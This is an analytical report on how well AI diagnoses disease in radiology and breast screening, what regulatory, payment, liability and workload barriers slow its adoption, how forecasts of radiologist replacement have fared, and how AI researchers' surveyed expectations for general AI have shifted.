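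The strongest trial in radiology is MASAI, in Sweden, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software rated the risk and marked suspicious spots, and usually one radiologist read the mammogram, or two if the risk was high. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results. The numbers of cancers found at screening come from an earlier report on the trial by Veronica Hernström and colleagues.

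| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers (found later, before the next screening was due or within two years) | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading. The drop in interval cancers, from 93 to 82, could easily be chance. The trial was designed only to show that AI didn't make this number much worse, and it succeeded.

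The gain in sensitivity doesn't yet show how many women benefited. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by all known cancers, which for the women screened with AI is 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%. That group had 420 known cancers and the other had 355, although random assignment should have given them about the same number. Many of the 65 extra cancers are presumably ones that doctors would otherwise have found at a later screening, when treatment might be harder. Others may have been so slow-growing that they would never have caused harm. Women benefit only from finding the first kind, and the trial results don't yet show how many there are of each.

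*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covered 463,094 women in Germany. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.7 when they didn't. They chose when to use it, so the two groups of mammograms may have differed despite the researchers' adjustments.

### Why test scores flatter the software

Researchers usually choose test cases in which disease is more common than in a clinic, and often harder or easier to detect. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, by Zhao, Packer and colleagues, pooled reader studies in which about half the patients had cancer. Doctors using AI had a pooled sensitivity of 79% and specificity of 87%. With 500 cancers among 1,000 scans, those rates give 395 correct alarms and 65 false ones, so 86% of alarms are correct. With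 six cancers among 1,000 people, a typical figure for breast screening, the same rates give about five correct alarms and 129 false ones, so fewer than 4% are correct.

Accuracy rates can also change with how the software is tested. According to *ESR Essentials*, guidance from European breast radiologists, mammography software beat doctors in reader studies but only matched them in studies that included every woman screened over a period. Doctors may be less careful when no one's health is at stake. The journal cases given to MAI-DxO included no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often it would diagnose disease in healthy people.

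The diagnosis an AI is scored against can be doubtful. For 52 of AMIE's 98 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis. It rested on a doctor's judgment, often about a condition that cleared up by itself. AMIE scored somewhat higher on those patients than on the 46 with a confirmed diagnosis. If a doctor reads AMIE's suggestions and records one of them as the diagnosis, that suggestion is scored as correct even if it is wrong.

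Mammography has a version of the same problem. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one program gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers. A test that counts only the cancers doctors found would therefore make the software look excellent, since it says nothing about the ones they missed. (Nobody could have seen some of the interval cancers on the mammogram, so 44.5% is better than it sounds.)

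Software also tends to lose accuracy at hospitals it wasn't trained on. John Zech and colleagues showed why in 2018 with a network that looked for pneumonia on chest X-rays. They trained it on images from two institutions, where 34% and about 1% of patients had pneumonia. A network could identify almost perfectly which institution an X-ray came from, which is a good clue to whether the patient has pneumonia. Given one patient with pneumonia and one without, the trained network ranked them correctly 93% of the time on new images from the same institutions, but 82% of the time at a third hospital, where that clue didn't help.

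This still happens with commercial systems. When Google's mammography software was run at 12 British sites, its scores had shifted from those in the earlier test, and researchers had to reset the threshold for flagging a case. Such a shift is fairly easy to correct if someone is checking for it.

Finally, the software often starts from information that a doctor has already gathered. An emergency patient's record contains what the nurse or doctor thought worth asking and writing down, so o1's accuracy depended partly on their work. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) found that ten models made diagnoses about as well as hospital staff, but the models had the radiologist's reports as well as the scans. With a cruder version of those reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score dropped from 3.28 to 2.90, and most of the other models also did worse. Accuracy can fall a lot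 when no professional has collected the facts, as Bean's experiment with the public showed.

Some biases count against the software. Studies usually test models that their makers have since replaced, and doctors in experiments often have more time than in a clinic, although they also lack their usual colleagues and tools. Published scores on written cases are probably lower than the best current models would achieve on those cases, but higher than they would achieve with patients.

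### Does a doctor with AI beat either alone?

Radiologists and software miss some of the same nodules on lung scans, because some nodules are hard for anyone to see. This limits how much combining them helps. In a hypothetical example from the radiologist Curtis Langlotz in Knowable Magazine, software finds 95% of nodules and radiologists find 90%. Together they would miss only 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% if their mistakes were independent, but they would miss more than that because their mistakes overlap. Someone also has to decide what to do when only one of them sees a nodule, and a doctor who overrules the software at the wrong times can be less accurate than the software alone.

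AI usually helps doctors interpret medical images. In the studies that Zhao and colleagues pooled, it raised doctors' sensitivity from 67% to 79% and their specificity from 82% to 87%. Half of the 34 studies in the review had a risk of bias, and in four of them doctors revised their first answer after seeing the software's, a design that had made mammography software look better than it was in 2001. The MASAI trial is much stronger evidence, but it had no group in which software worked alone, so it can't show whether radiologists using the software did better than the software would have alone.

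On written cases, AI has sometimes done better alone than with a doctor. In an experiment by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through six cases. The median score was 76% for those with GPT-4 and 74% for those with only ordinary references. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with GPT-4 could have matched that by copying its answers, so they must often have ignored it or asked it the wrong questions.

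Doctors can also make mistakes by trusting AI too much. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists got about 80% of mammograms right when the rating was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced got 46% right when the rating was wrong.

In a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments from many fields, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than the people alone when they were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. If that holds in medicine, having a doctor check each answer will help less as the software improves, and dividing the work between them may be more useful. The MASAI trial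 partly divided the work, by using software to decide which mammograms needed a second radiologist.

Clinicians can also benefit from AI without performing as well as it does. At Penda, the tool stayed in the background until it detected a possible mistake, so clinicians didn't have to remember to consult it. But no form of AI help is guaranteed to improve accuracy. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes a trial in which certified software saved doctors time but didn't make their diagnoses more accurate.

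### Was Hinton right about capability?

Hinton didn't say which of a radiologist's tasks he meant, and whether his forecast had come true by his five-year and ten-year deadlines depends on the task.

| Task | By October 2021 | By October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detect one finding on one type of image | Right for many findings on chest X-rays, wrong for breast screening | Right for many findings, probably including breast cancer |
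| Write a full report on any scan | Wrong | Not shown |
| Work out what is wrong with an unselected patient from scans and history | Wrong | Not shown |

Hinton was arguably right, because he was talking about recognizing patterns in images, a subject he knew. Seah's program did this better than radiologists on most of the findings tested, three months before his first deadline. By 2026 Google's software was catching more breast cancers than the first reader, with slightly more false alarms. Knowable Magazine concludes that Hinton was correct about performance and that radiologists now work alongside AI that matches or exceeds them. It also reports that about 1,400 AI devices have been cleared in the United States, three-quarters of them for radiology. The programs are narrow, but human radiologists specialize too, and a breast radiologist isn't considered incompetent for reading brain scans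 poorly. Enough narrow programs together might outperform a hospital's radiologists, and this may be unproven only because nobody has run the trial.

The case for calling the "better than radiologists" forecast wrong is that the phrase normally means better at what radiologists do when they read scans. Radiologists look for anything abnormal, including things nobody asked about, while most narrow programs look only for what their makers chose. Someone has to pick the program and notice what it wasn't built to detect. General models could in principle look for everything, but in November 2025 they scored 51% on RadLE, compared with 83% for radiologists. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) tested GPT-5 on brain scans, tissue slides and mammograms and judged it not quite ready for independent clinical use. The autonomous product with the best record in chest X-rays passes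 most of them to radiologists.

The case for calling Hinton's forecast wrong is stronger for 2021. He called the outcome "completely obvious" and did not limit it to particular findings. At the deadline, software still performed worse than single radiologists in breast screening, a field with unusually plentiful data. If "completely obvious" meant a 95% chance within five years, his Brier score for that date is 0.95² = 0.90, close to the worst possible score of 1.

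The gap is much smaller for 2026. The claim is true of enough single findings that a narrower version, such as "better than the average radiologist at spotting many common abnormalities", would have come true on time. The published evidence still doesn't support the claim as he worded it, because nobody has shown that software reads the full range of a hospital's scans better than its radiologists do. Newer models may already be able to do this, and a large trial of software working alone on unselected scans could show it.

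## Why has AI not replaced diagnosticians, and what is predicted next?

To replace radiologists, a program has to do more than read scans as well as they do. Its makers first have to show that it works on ordinary patients, and a regulator has to let it work without a doctor. Insurers have to pay for its readings, and someone has to accept liability for its mistakes. It also has to save a hospital more time than it takes up. Even then, hospitals need fewer radiologists only if the number of scans grows more slowly than the number each radiologist can handle. Anyone who forecasts that AI will replace diagnosticians by a certain date is assuming that all of this will have happened by then.

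### Proof and authorization

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates imaging software in two categories, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Makers of assistive software, whose results a doctor must check and sign, only have to show that it matches a product already on the market. Makers of autonomous software, which works without a doctor, must also show that it will reject any scan it can't handle, such as a blurred image or one from an unusual scanner. The FDA requires more of autonomous software because a hidden defect could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed.

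Almost all the products on the US market are assistants. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that about 96% of the 1,430 AI devices the FDA authorized between September 1995 and December 2025 went through the streamlined 510(k) process. In that process, a maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The FDA's September 2026 list had 1,614 entries, according to IntuitionLabs.

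These totals don't show how many devices can work without a doctor, but Mousa puts the number at "a few". The best known are IDx-DR and two later rivals, EyeArt and AEYE-DS. All three look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, so they take no work from radiologists. IDx-DR can be used only on adults who haven't already been diagnosed with the disease. If glare or poor focus spoils the photographs, it has to stop and refer the patient to a specialist.

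The number of authorizations is therefore a poor guide to how close AI is to replacing anyone, as GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) also warns. About 60% of radiology models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, but only a minority of American scans are for these conditions. Testing can also be limited. Among models from 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested on data from only one hospital. A developer of mammography software, commenting on Mousa's article in Works in Progress, says that makers typically test on about 300 cases and drop any on which three radiologists disagree. If so, the tests leave out many of the hardest cases.

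In April 2026 the FDA refused to relax its rules even for software that only assists doctors. The software company Harrison.ai had asked it to exempt four types of radiology software from 510(k) review under certain conditions. Carey reports the FDA's reasons in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The FDA had put every product of one type on hold before clearing it, partly because of problems with test methods or results, even though many of the makers had won authorization for similar software before. The FDA also rejected the argument that radiologists would notice the software's mistakes. When a program marks a suspicious spot on a mammogram, the doctor often can't tell whether the mark is right without a biopsy.

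The FDA suggested that makers instead use predetermined change control plans, which let it approve certain updates in advance. This partly addresses Mousa's complaint that makers need new approval whenever they retrain a model.

Europe has gone further. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced EU certification for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist. *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026) calls this the first such clearance in breast screening, four years after ChestLink's for chest X-rays. At least one radiologist still reads each of the remaining mammograms. According to Vara, a monitoring system switches a clinic back to having radiologists read every mammogram if the software's performance drifts outside set limits. The published evidence is indirect, because Vara's large German study tested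 software that advised radiologists, not software working alone.

This method could save radiologists a lot of work if European screening programmes adopt it. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, so screening 1,000 women takes 2,000 readings. If the software cleared 600 of those women, radiologists would do 800 readings, or 400 if only one radiologist read each remaining mammogram.

But EU certification doesn't oblige any country to use the software, and national screening guidelines will determine how widely it is used. EU radiation law also makes a qualified practitioner responsible for each medical exposure, including the evaluation of its result. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest. Vara presents its monitoring system as the oversight the Act requires. If regulators agree, the Act won't require a person to look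 at every image.

American law is stricter on this point. The Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 requires a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram. Vara's method would be illegal in the United States, even with perfect test results and FDA authorization, unless the law changed.

### Payment and liability

Medicare pays for reading a scan as a physician's service and requires a written interpretation. A hospital that let software read scans alone could still charge for taking the images, but it would normally lose the fee for reading them. Medicare does pay for some automated readings, such as the analysis of retinal photographs, which has had a billing code since 2021.

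Medicare also pays for some software that works alongside a doctor. *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* (2026), a company announcement, lists codes under which hospitals can bill for AI analysis of lung nodules and of calcium in the heart's arteries. Such payments help AI spread, but they are added to the radiologist's fee and give no one a reason to do without the radiologist. They can also continue after evidence has turned against the software. Medicare paid about $7 extra for each screening mammogram read with the older detection software until 2018, eleven years after Fenton's unfavourable study.

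Radiologists may not keep all the benefit of faster reading. In 2026 Medicare cut the part of its fees that covers the doctor's own work by 2.5% for most services not billed by time, including reading scans. It made the cut on the assumption that doctors become more efficient. If AI speeds up reading, Medicare will have a reason to cut further.

Liability is a bigger obstacle to autonomous software. Diagnostic errors account for roughly a third of malpractice payouts in the United States. Mousa reports that insurers' contracts now often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, because one faulty program could injure many patients. Without that insurance, a hospital that let software sign reports would be liable for its errors unless the maker accepted liability. The maker of IDx-DR promises to reimburse clinics for harm from the program's errors if they used it as the FDA's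 label prescribes. A maker can afford this more easily for software that checks for one disease than for software that reads any scan and could miss anything visible on it.

Even assistive software can increase a doctor's legal risk. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality if AI had flagged it. The developer who commented in Works in Progress recalls a conversation with a manager at a large US hospital organization about keeping his software's findings out of patients' records to avoid lawsuits. This is one person's account, but the experiment suggests that the manager had reason to worry about lawsuits.

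### Fitting software into the working day

Most AI programs for radiology answer one question about one type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to get help with a day's scans. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz says that detection and triage software can slow radiologists down because they have to work out which of the software's findings are true. Triage software, which moves urgent scans to the top of the list, may help the sickest patients but doesn't reduce the number of scans to read.

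Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used any AI. In a 2025 survey, only 19% of respondents who had started piloting or deploying AI in radiology reported a high degree of success. An interviewee in Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists reality is far more complicated* (2026) compares today's medical AI to early self-driving cars, which needed twice as many people as a normal car.

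Hospitals also have to check that software works on their own scanners and keeps working. The American College of Radiology (ACR), which represents the profession, has launched an accreditation programme for radiology facilities that use AI. Jeffries (2026), in *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*, reports that it will begin with ten pilot sites in 2027. According to Knowable Magazine, more than a quarter of the doctors in a 2026 American Medical Association survey said they had received no AI training.

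Software that drafts a whole report could save more time than single-purpose programs. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) reports a preliminary 18% gain in efficiency from one such model, made by Cognita. The breakthrough designation speeds up the FDA's review but doesn't authorize the product. In Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* (November 2026), Cognita's parent company claimed gains of 27% for CT scans and 31% for X-rays.

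These figures come from the company that makes the product, and radiologists still review, edit and sign the reports. Connecticut Hospital Association's *DAILY NEWS CLIP* (2026) reports that the FDA had authorized no software of this kind as of June 2026, although some practices were already using it in research studies. Programs that only summarize a radiologist's findings may reach the market sooner. Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute says in AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that the new guidance could make this easier, but that the FDA still regulates anything that analyses the image itself.

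### How much of the job is reading images?

The usual evidence that radiologists do much more than read images comes from Dhanoa, Dhesi and colleagues (2013), in *The Evolving Role of the Radiologist*. In late 2012 an observer followed 14 radiologists at three hospitals in the Vancouver area for about 154 hours. Yee (2013), in *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images*, gives the results:

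| Activity | Share of the working day |
|---|---|
| Interpreting images | 36.4% |
| Supervising scans, image-guided procedures, teaching, meetings, consulting other doctors and caring for patients | 43.8% |
| Deciding how to carry out requested scans | 12.7% |
| Personal time | 7.1% |

A reader of Works in Progress objected that the total includes meals, as well as teaching and procedures that many radiologists don't do. The researchers excluded interventional radiologists, who specialize in procedures, but the diagnostic radiologists they followed also did some.

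Leaving out personal time raises the share of time spent reading images only to 39% (36.4 / 92.9). But a radiologist who did nothing from the second row of the table would spend 74% of the remaining time on images (36.4 / 49.1). Someone who reads scans from home all day may be closer to that figure, or above it. *Getting the measure of radiological workload* gives a separate 2009 estimate that about 32% of radiologists' time goes on work that can't be counted in reports, which leaves about two-thirds for work that can.

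AI's effect on jobs depends partly on how much of the day radiologists spend reading images. If AI halved reading time and the rest of the work grew in line with the number of scans, a radiologist who spends 36.4% of the day on images could handle 22% more scans, while one who spends 74% could handle 59% more. The argument that AI can take over only a third of the job is therefore reasonable for the radiologists in the Vancouver study, but much weaker for those who spend most of the day reading scans.

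### Can cheaper scans keep radiologists busy?

Mousa, like Hinton in 2026, uses elastic demand to explain why faster reading hasn't put radiologists out of work. We can use invented numbers to work out how elastic demand would have to be for this explanation to hold.

Suppose that reading makes up 30% of the cost of a scan, that radiologists do nothing else, and that AI halves the time it takes. If the whole saving goes into the price, the price falls by 15%, but the number of scans has to double to keep all the radiologists equally busy. With a constant price elasticity *e*, that requires

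(1 / 0.85)ᵉ = 2

e = ln 2 / ln(1 / 0.85) ≈ 4.3

An elasticity of 4.3 means that a 1% price cut brings about 4.3% more scans. Estimates for medical care are far lower. The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which gave American families different levels of insurance in the 1970s and early 1980s, found an elasticity of about 0.2. At that elasticity, a 15% price cut would bring about 3% more scans, and the radiologists would have work for about half their time.

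The argument still fails if AI saves less time. If AI let radiologists read 18% more scans an hour, the price would fall by less than 5% and the elasticity needed would still be about 3.5. As long as reading is 30% of the cost, the elasticity needed can't drop below 1 / 0.30, or about 3.3. Insured patients also pay only part of the price, so many would hardly notice a cut.

Mousa's historical example is hospitals' switch from film to digital images in the early 2000s. It depends mostly on shorter waits, not lower prices. At Vancouver General, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. Across digitized departments, the median time to report an emergency patient's X-ray after discharge fell from 76 hours to 38. In the United States, imaging per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, and according to Mousa no radiologists lost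 their jobs.

Faster scanners also contributed to that rise, and a radiologist commenting in Works in Progress says that CT and MRI use was growing long before hospitals went digital. Shorter waits probably explain part of the 60%, but these figures don't show how much.

Demand for imaging is also rising for reasons unrelated to AI. The American College of Radiology (ACR)'s *Chapter Champions* lists an ageing population, more insured patients, wider uses of imaging and overuse by doctors who aren't radiologists. However, a 2025 projection by Eric Christensen and colleagues at the Neiman Health Policy Institute, which the ACR founded, attributed most of the expected increase in American imaging to population growth rather than ageing.

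The simplest explanation for the lack of job losses is that AI has so far saved little time overall. If demand grew by 3% a year, it would absorb an 18% gain in output per radiologist in less than six years, but a doubling would take more than 23 years. Hospitals with vacancies and backlogs can also use a lot of extra capacity before they need fewer people. Demand has therefore been able to offset modest gains, but it probably couldn't offset a rapid doubling of output per radiologist.

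### Do the barriers protect patients or doctors' incomes?

Dranove and Garthwaite (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Evolution of the Healthcare Value Chain*, argue that medical AI may need the support of the doctors it threatens. Doctors have resisted outside judgment before. In the 1950s their organizations opposed schemes that paid for surgery only if a second surgeon approved it. Later, insurers hired companies that used computer algorithms to decide whether a treatment was justified. Doctors complained that these reviews wasted time and ignored what they knew about their patients. The reviews also threatened doctors' incomes and authority.

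After a political backlash, insurers had made such reviews purely advisory by the early 2000s. The doctors had a financial interest in this outcome and seem to have been defending their position, but they also had a reasonable case, because studies had failed to find consistent savings from the reviews, as Dranove and Garthwaite note.

The American College of Radiology (ACR) is in a similar position today. Its *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026) says the college represents more than 40,000 members, most of whose specialties depend on imaging. AuntMinnie's *ACR sends FDA a wish list for AI device 510(k) exemption petition* reports that the ACR wanted any exemption to cover fewer makers and products, with more openness about how the products perform. The ACR also asked the FDA to ensure that users had suitable clinical qualifications. All of these conditions could protect patients, and the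 last could also protect radiologists from competition.

HealthDay's *Odds of Imaging Order Higher When Clinicians Self-Interpret* (2026) describes a study by Christensen and colleagues of 24.2 million visits by Medicare patients. Providers who interpreted all their own scans had nearly three times the odds of ordering one as providers who interpreted none. Christensen suggests stricter standards for non-radiologists who interpret scans. These might reduce needless scans, and would also send more of the remaining work to radiologists.

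Software makers have the opposite interest. Harrison.ai's *Closing the AI innovation gap* says that patients lose out when products reach the United States later than other countries. It claims that the 48 public comments on the company's petition broadly agreed on this, although most opposed the exemption itself.

Barriers to automated diagnosis can be judged by what evidence would remove them. The FDA's requirements mainly protect patients. A maker can meet them with better tests, and the history of mammography software shows what can happen when a product spreads before anyone has tested it properly in practice. But US law also requires a physician to interpret every mammogram, however strong the evidence for the software. This law was sensible in 1992 and is still defensible while the evidence for autonomous screening is indirect. If European programmes show that the software is safe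 on its own, the law will mostly protect physicians' incomes.

### Forecasts still open

The main forecasts about doctors that have yet to come due differ in which of these barriers they expect to fall.

| Forecast | Deadline | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Bill Gates: great medical advice will be free and commonplace | Early 2035 | Ordinary people would have to get good results from AI advice |
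| Elon Musk: robots will be better than the best surgeons, and more numerous than human surgeons | About early 2029 | Robots' abilities, their production and every barrier to using them |
| Mitchell Katz: AI could already replace many radiologists | None | Authorization, payment and liability |
| US Bureau of Labor Statistics: about 5% more radiologists than in 2024 | 2034 | Little |
| Neiman Institute: at least 26% more radiologists than in 2023 | 2055 | Little |

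Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said on *The Tonight Show* in February 2025 that AI would make great medical advice and tutoring free and commonplace over the next decade. Asked whether people would still be needed, he said "not for most things", which is too vague to score. The part about medical advice is the most plausible forecast in the table, because people can already ask a chatbot without waiting for a hospital or an insurer. It is doubtful that the advice will be "great", though, since chatbots didn't help the public in Bean's experiment.

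Musk's forecast is the least plausible. On a podcast in January 2026, he said that Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, would surpass the best human surgeons in about three years, and that more robots than people would then be capable of great surgery. The world has more than a million surgeons, so Tesla would have to build more than a million surgical robots by about 2029 and get hospitals to use them. In 2025, Ji Woong Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University had a robot clip and cut, without human help, the ducts and arteries of eight gallbladders from dead pigs. Trials on living patients, authorization and insurance would all have to follow within three years. Musk also agreed on the podcast that medical school was pointless, which repeats Hinton's mistake of turning a forecast about machines into career advice.

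Katz runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes him as saying in 2026, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." His claim is conditional on regulators allowing it, so their refusal would not prove him wrong. The commentary replies that AI is not ready to replace radiologists in any meaningful way and that replacing them would move the risk to patients.

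Katz may be close to right about breast screening, since European regulators now allow software to clear some mammograms alone. For radiology as a whole, nobody has published the evidence he would need. David Lubarsky, who runs another New York hospital network and spoke on the same panel, later made a narrower claim. In Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI*, he says AI is right 99.97% of the time for low-risk patients with an "essentially negative scan". But the hospital doesn't know a scan is negative until a person or software has read it. A useful figure would be how many of the scans that AI classifies as normal turn out to show disease.

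The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects slower growth than the roughly 10% of the past ten years. Its forecast could still be right if AI improved a lot but hospitals adopted it gradually. It would probably be wrong if American law allowed AI to read common scans on its own within the next few years.

In the Neiman Institute's forecast, Christensen and colleagues projected that the number of radiologists would grow by 26% by 2055 if training places stayed fixed, and by about 40% if places kept increasing. The forecast is based on training and retirement, so it doesn't establish that hospitals will want to hire them all. The same group projected that demand for imaging would grow by 17% to 27%, depending on the type of scan, if people of each age kept having as many scans as they do now.

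A modest gain from AI could therefore turn a shortage into a surplus. If Mosaic's 27% gain for CT applied to all reading, and reading took up 36.4% of the job, each radiologist could handle about 8% more scans. With 26% more radiologists, total capacity would rise by 36% (1.26 × 1.08 = 1.36), which is more than demand is projected to grow. The extra capacity would first cover today's vacancies. After that, radiologists would have enough work only if patients had more scans each, as happened in the 2000s.

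Jan Beger, Amine Korchi and Christoph Agten present three scenarios for a radiologist's job in 2035, described in Mehr News Agency's *پیش بینی آینده رادیولوژیستها باوجود هوش مصنوعی*. All three give AI more independence in routine work and leave a person responsible for the patient's care. They differ on the number, security and pay of radiologists' jobs. In Korchi's optimistic scenario, AI makes radiologists more productive without reducing their numbers, because demand for scans and new diagnostic services grows faster than each radiologist's output. The number of training places US hospitals offer is a yearly check on whether they expect this too. If hospitals offer far fewer than the 1,239 diagnostic radiology places of 2026 while plenty of doctors still apply, they will have begun to plan for fewer radiologists.

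## When do researchers, forecasters and company heads expect general AI?

AI researchers now expect general AI about twenty years earlier than they did in 2016, but the date they give still depends heavily on how the question is worded. AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys, asking researchers almost the same questions four times. For its 2016 and 2022 surveys it invited people who had published at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Since 2023 it has also invited authors from three more conferences and a journal.

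| Survey | Invited | Replied | HLMI median | FAOL median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | about 4,300 | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | about 20,000 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 (10%) | 2042 | 2098 |

The figures for the fourth survey come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026, 21 months after asking the questions, so the respondents had seen neither GPT-5 nor GPT-6 Astra. It analysed 1,580 of the replies, after removing people whom it had invited by mistake. (Portfolio gives 2059 as the HLMI median for 2022, which is the year AI Impacts first published. Small corrections to the code and data later moved it to 2060.)

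The median forecast year for high-level machine intelligence was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away by the end of 2024. Most of the change happened between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which OpenAI launched ChatGPT and GPT-4. Inviting researchers from more venues doesn't seem to explain the change, since Grace and colleagues found that it had no notable effect on opinion.

While the expected date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, the dates for 32 specific tasks included in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and eleven of them moved later. Some difference is natural, because a general speed-up brings a distant date forward by more years than a near one. But the expected wait for HLMI fell by roughly 35%, and the same reduction would have brought a task seven years away about two and a half years closer. Researchers seem instead to have changed their minds about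 how much would still be missing once machines could do the listed tasks.

### What the combined curve hides

AI Impacts turns each person's answers into a probability curve and averages the curves. This keeps extreme answers from dominating, since someone sure that HLMI will come in the year 3000 has the same effect on the 2047 figure as someone sure it will come in 2200. But the average can describe a view that nobody holds. If one respondent in ten were certain of HLMI by 2027 and the rest were certain it would come later, the average curve would show a 10% chance by 2027. The 2023 survey did give 10% by 2027, and the average alone doesn't show whether many researchers thought HLMI had a small chance of arriving by then or a few were confident that it would.

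The answers can be combined in other ways. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* introduces a report by Tom Adamczewski that revises the original analysis and includes open-source code, so anyone can try a different method on the same data.

In the 2023 survey, 46% of those asked said they disagreed a moderate amount with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI will arrive, and 10% said they disagreed a lot.

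### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents one of two forms of its question about HLMI. The fixed-probability form asks in how many years HLMI will have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing. The fixed-year form asks how likely HLMI is to exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023, answers to the first form put the 50% date in 2040, and answers to the second put it 17 years later, in 2057.

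The published median of 2047 is a compromise between the two. Earlier surveys showed a gap in the same direction, and nobody has a tested explanation for it.

The gap between HLMI and full automation of labour (FAOL) was even larger, at 69 years in 2023. Differences between respondents are again unlikely to explain it, because the questions were assigned at random. But before dating FAOL, respondents had to consider the four jobs mentioned earlier and also name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics, followed by science and health care. Thinking about the hardest job to automate may well lead people to give a later date for automating all jobs.

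That could make the FAOL answers better considered. People often underestimate how long a project will take when they don't think through its parts, and the HLMI question lets respondents skip that step. But if some respondents read FAOL as requiring adoption, the FAOL dates are too late for a capability forecast. The results don't show which mistake is more common.

Both gaps probably exist because many researchers have no settled date in mind and work one out when asked. Only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 said the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. People who haven't already settled on a date will rely on whatever the question supplies, such as a list of years or a list of jobs.

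So the surveys are better evidence of how opinion has changed than of when general AI will arrive. AI Impacts has kept its wording almost constant, and any bias it causes should affect each round similarly. The change from 2022 to 2023 is also too large for the question forms to explain, since even the later of the two 2023 dates was slightly earlier than the combined 2022 date. But quoting 2047 without 2116, or 2042 without 2098, makes researchers seem much surer than they are.

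Another weakness of these surveys is that researchers may be dating a general idea of human-level AI and paying little attention to the definition. *Forecasting AI Progress*, by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, reports a 2019 survey whose respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would outperform the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. AI Impacts got almost the same date in 2016 and 2022 for the much harder achievement of outperforming everyone at everything. If researchers were following the definitions, they must think machines will master the last tenth of tasks almost immediately after the rest.

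Zhang's team also surveyed some of the 2016 respondents again. This group's combined date for the original, harder definition moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was too small for the change to be significant, but the result does not suggest that researchers had already begun giving earlier dates before 2020.

### Who answers the surveys

A reader commenting on AI Impacts' account of the 2023 survey objected that 85% of those invited hadn't replied, and that people unworried by AI might not have opened the survey. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers that a 15% response rate is normal or better for a survey of this kind. A review of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but predicted a rate of only about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. A similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a response rate of 4%.

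AI Impacts also took precautions against bias in who replied. It wrote to every author it could reach, paid respondents (many received $50), and described the subject in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. Its best evidence against bias is that respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome as everyone else. That result concerns risk, so it doesn't show whether people who reply expect general AI sooner than people who don't.

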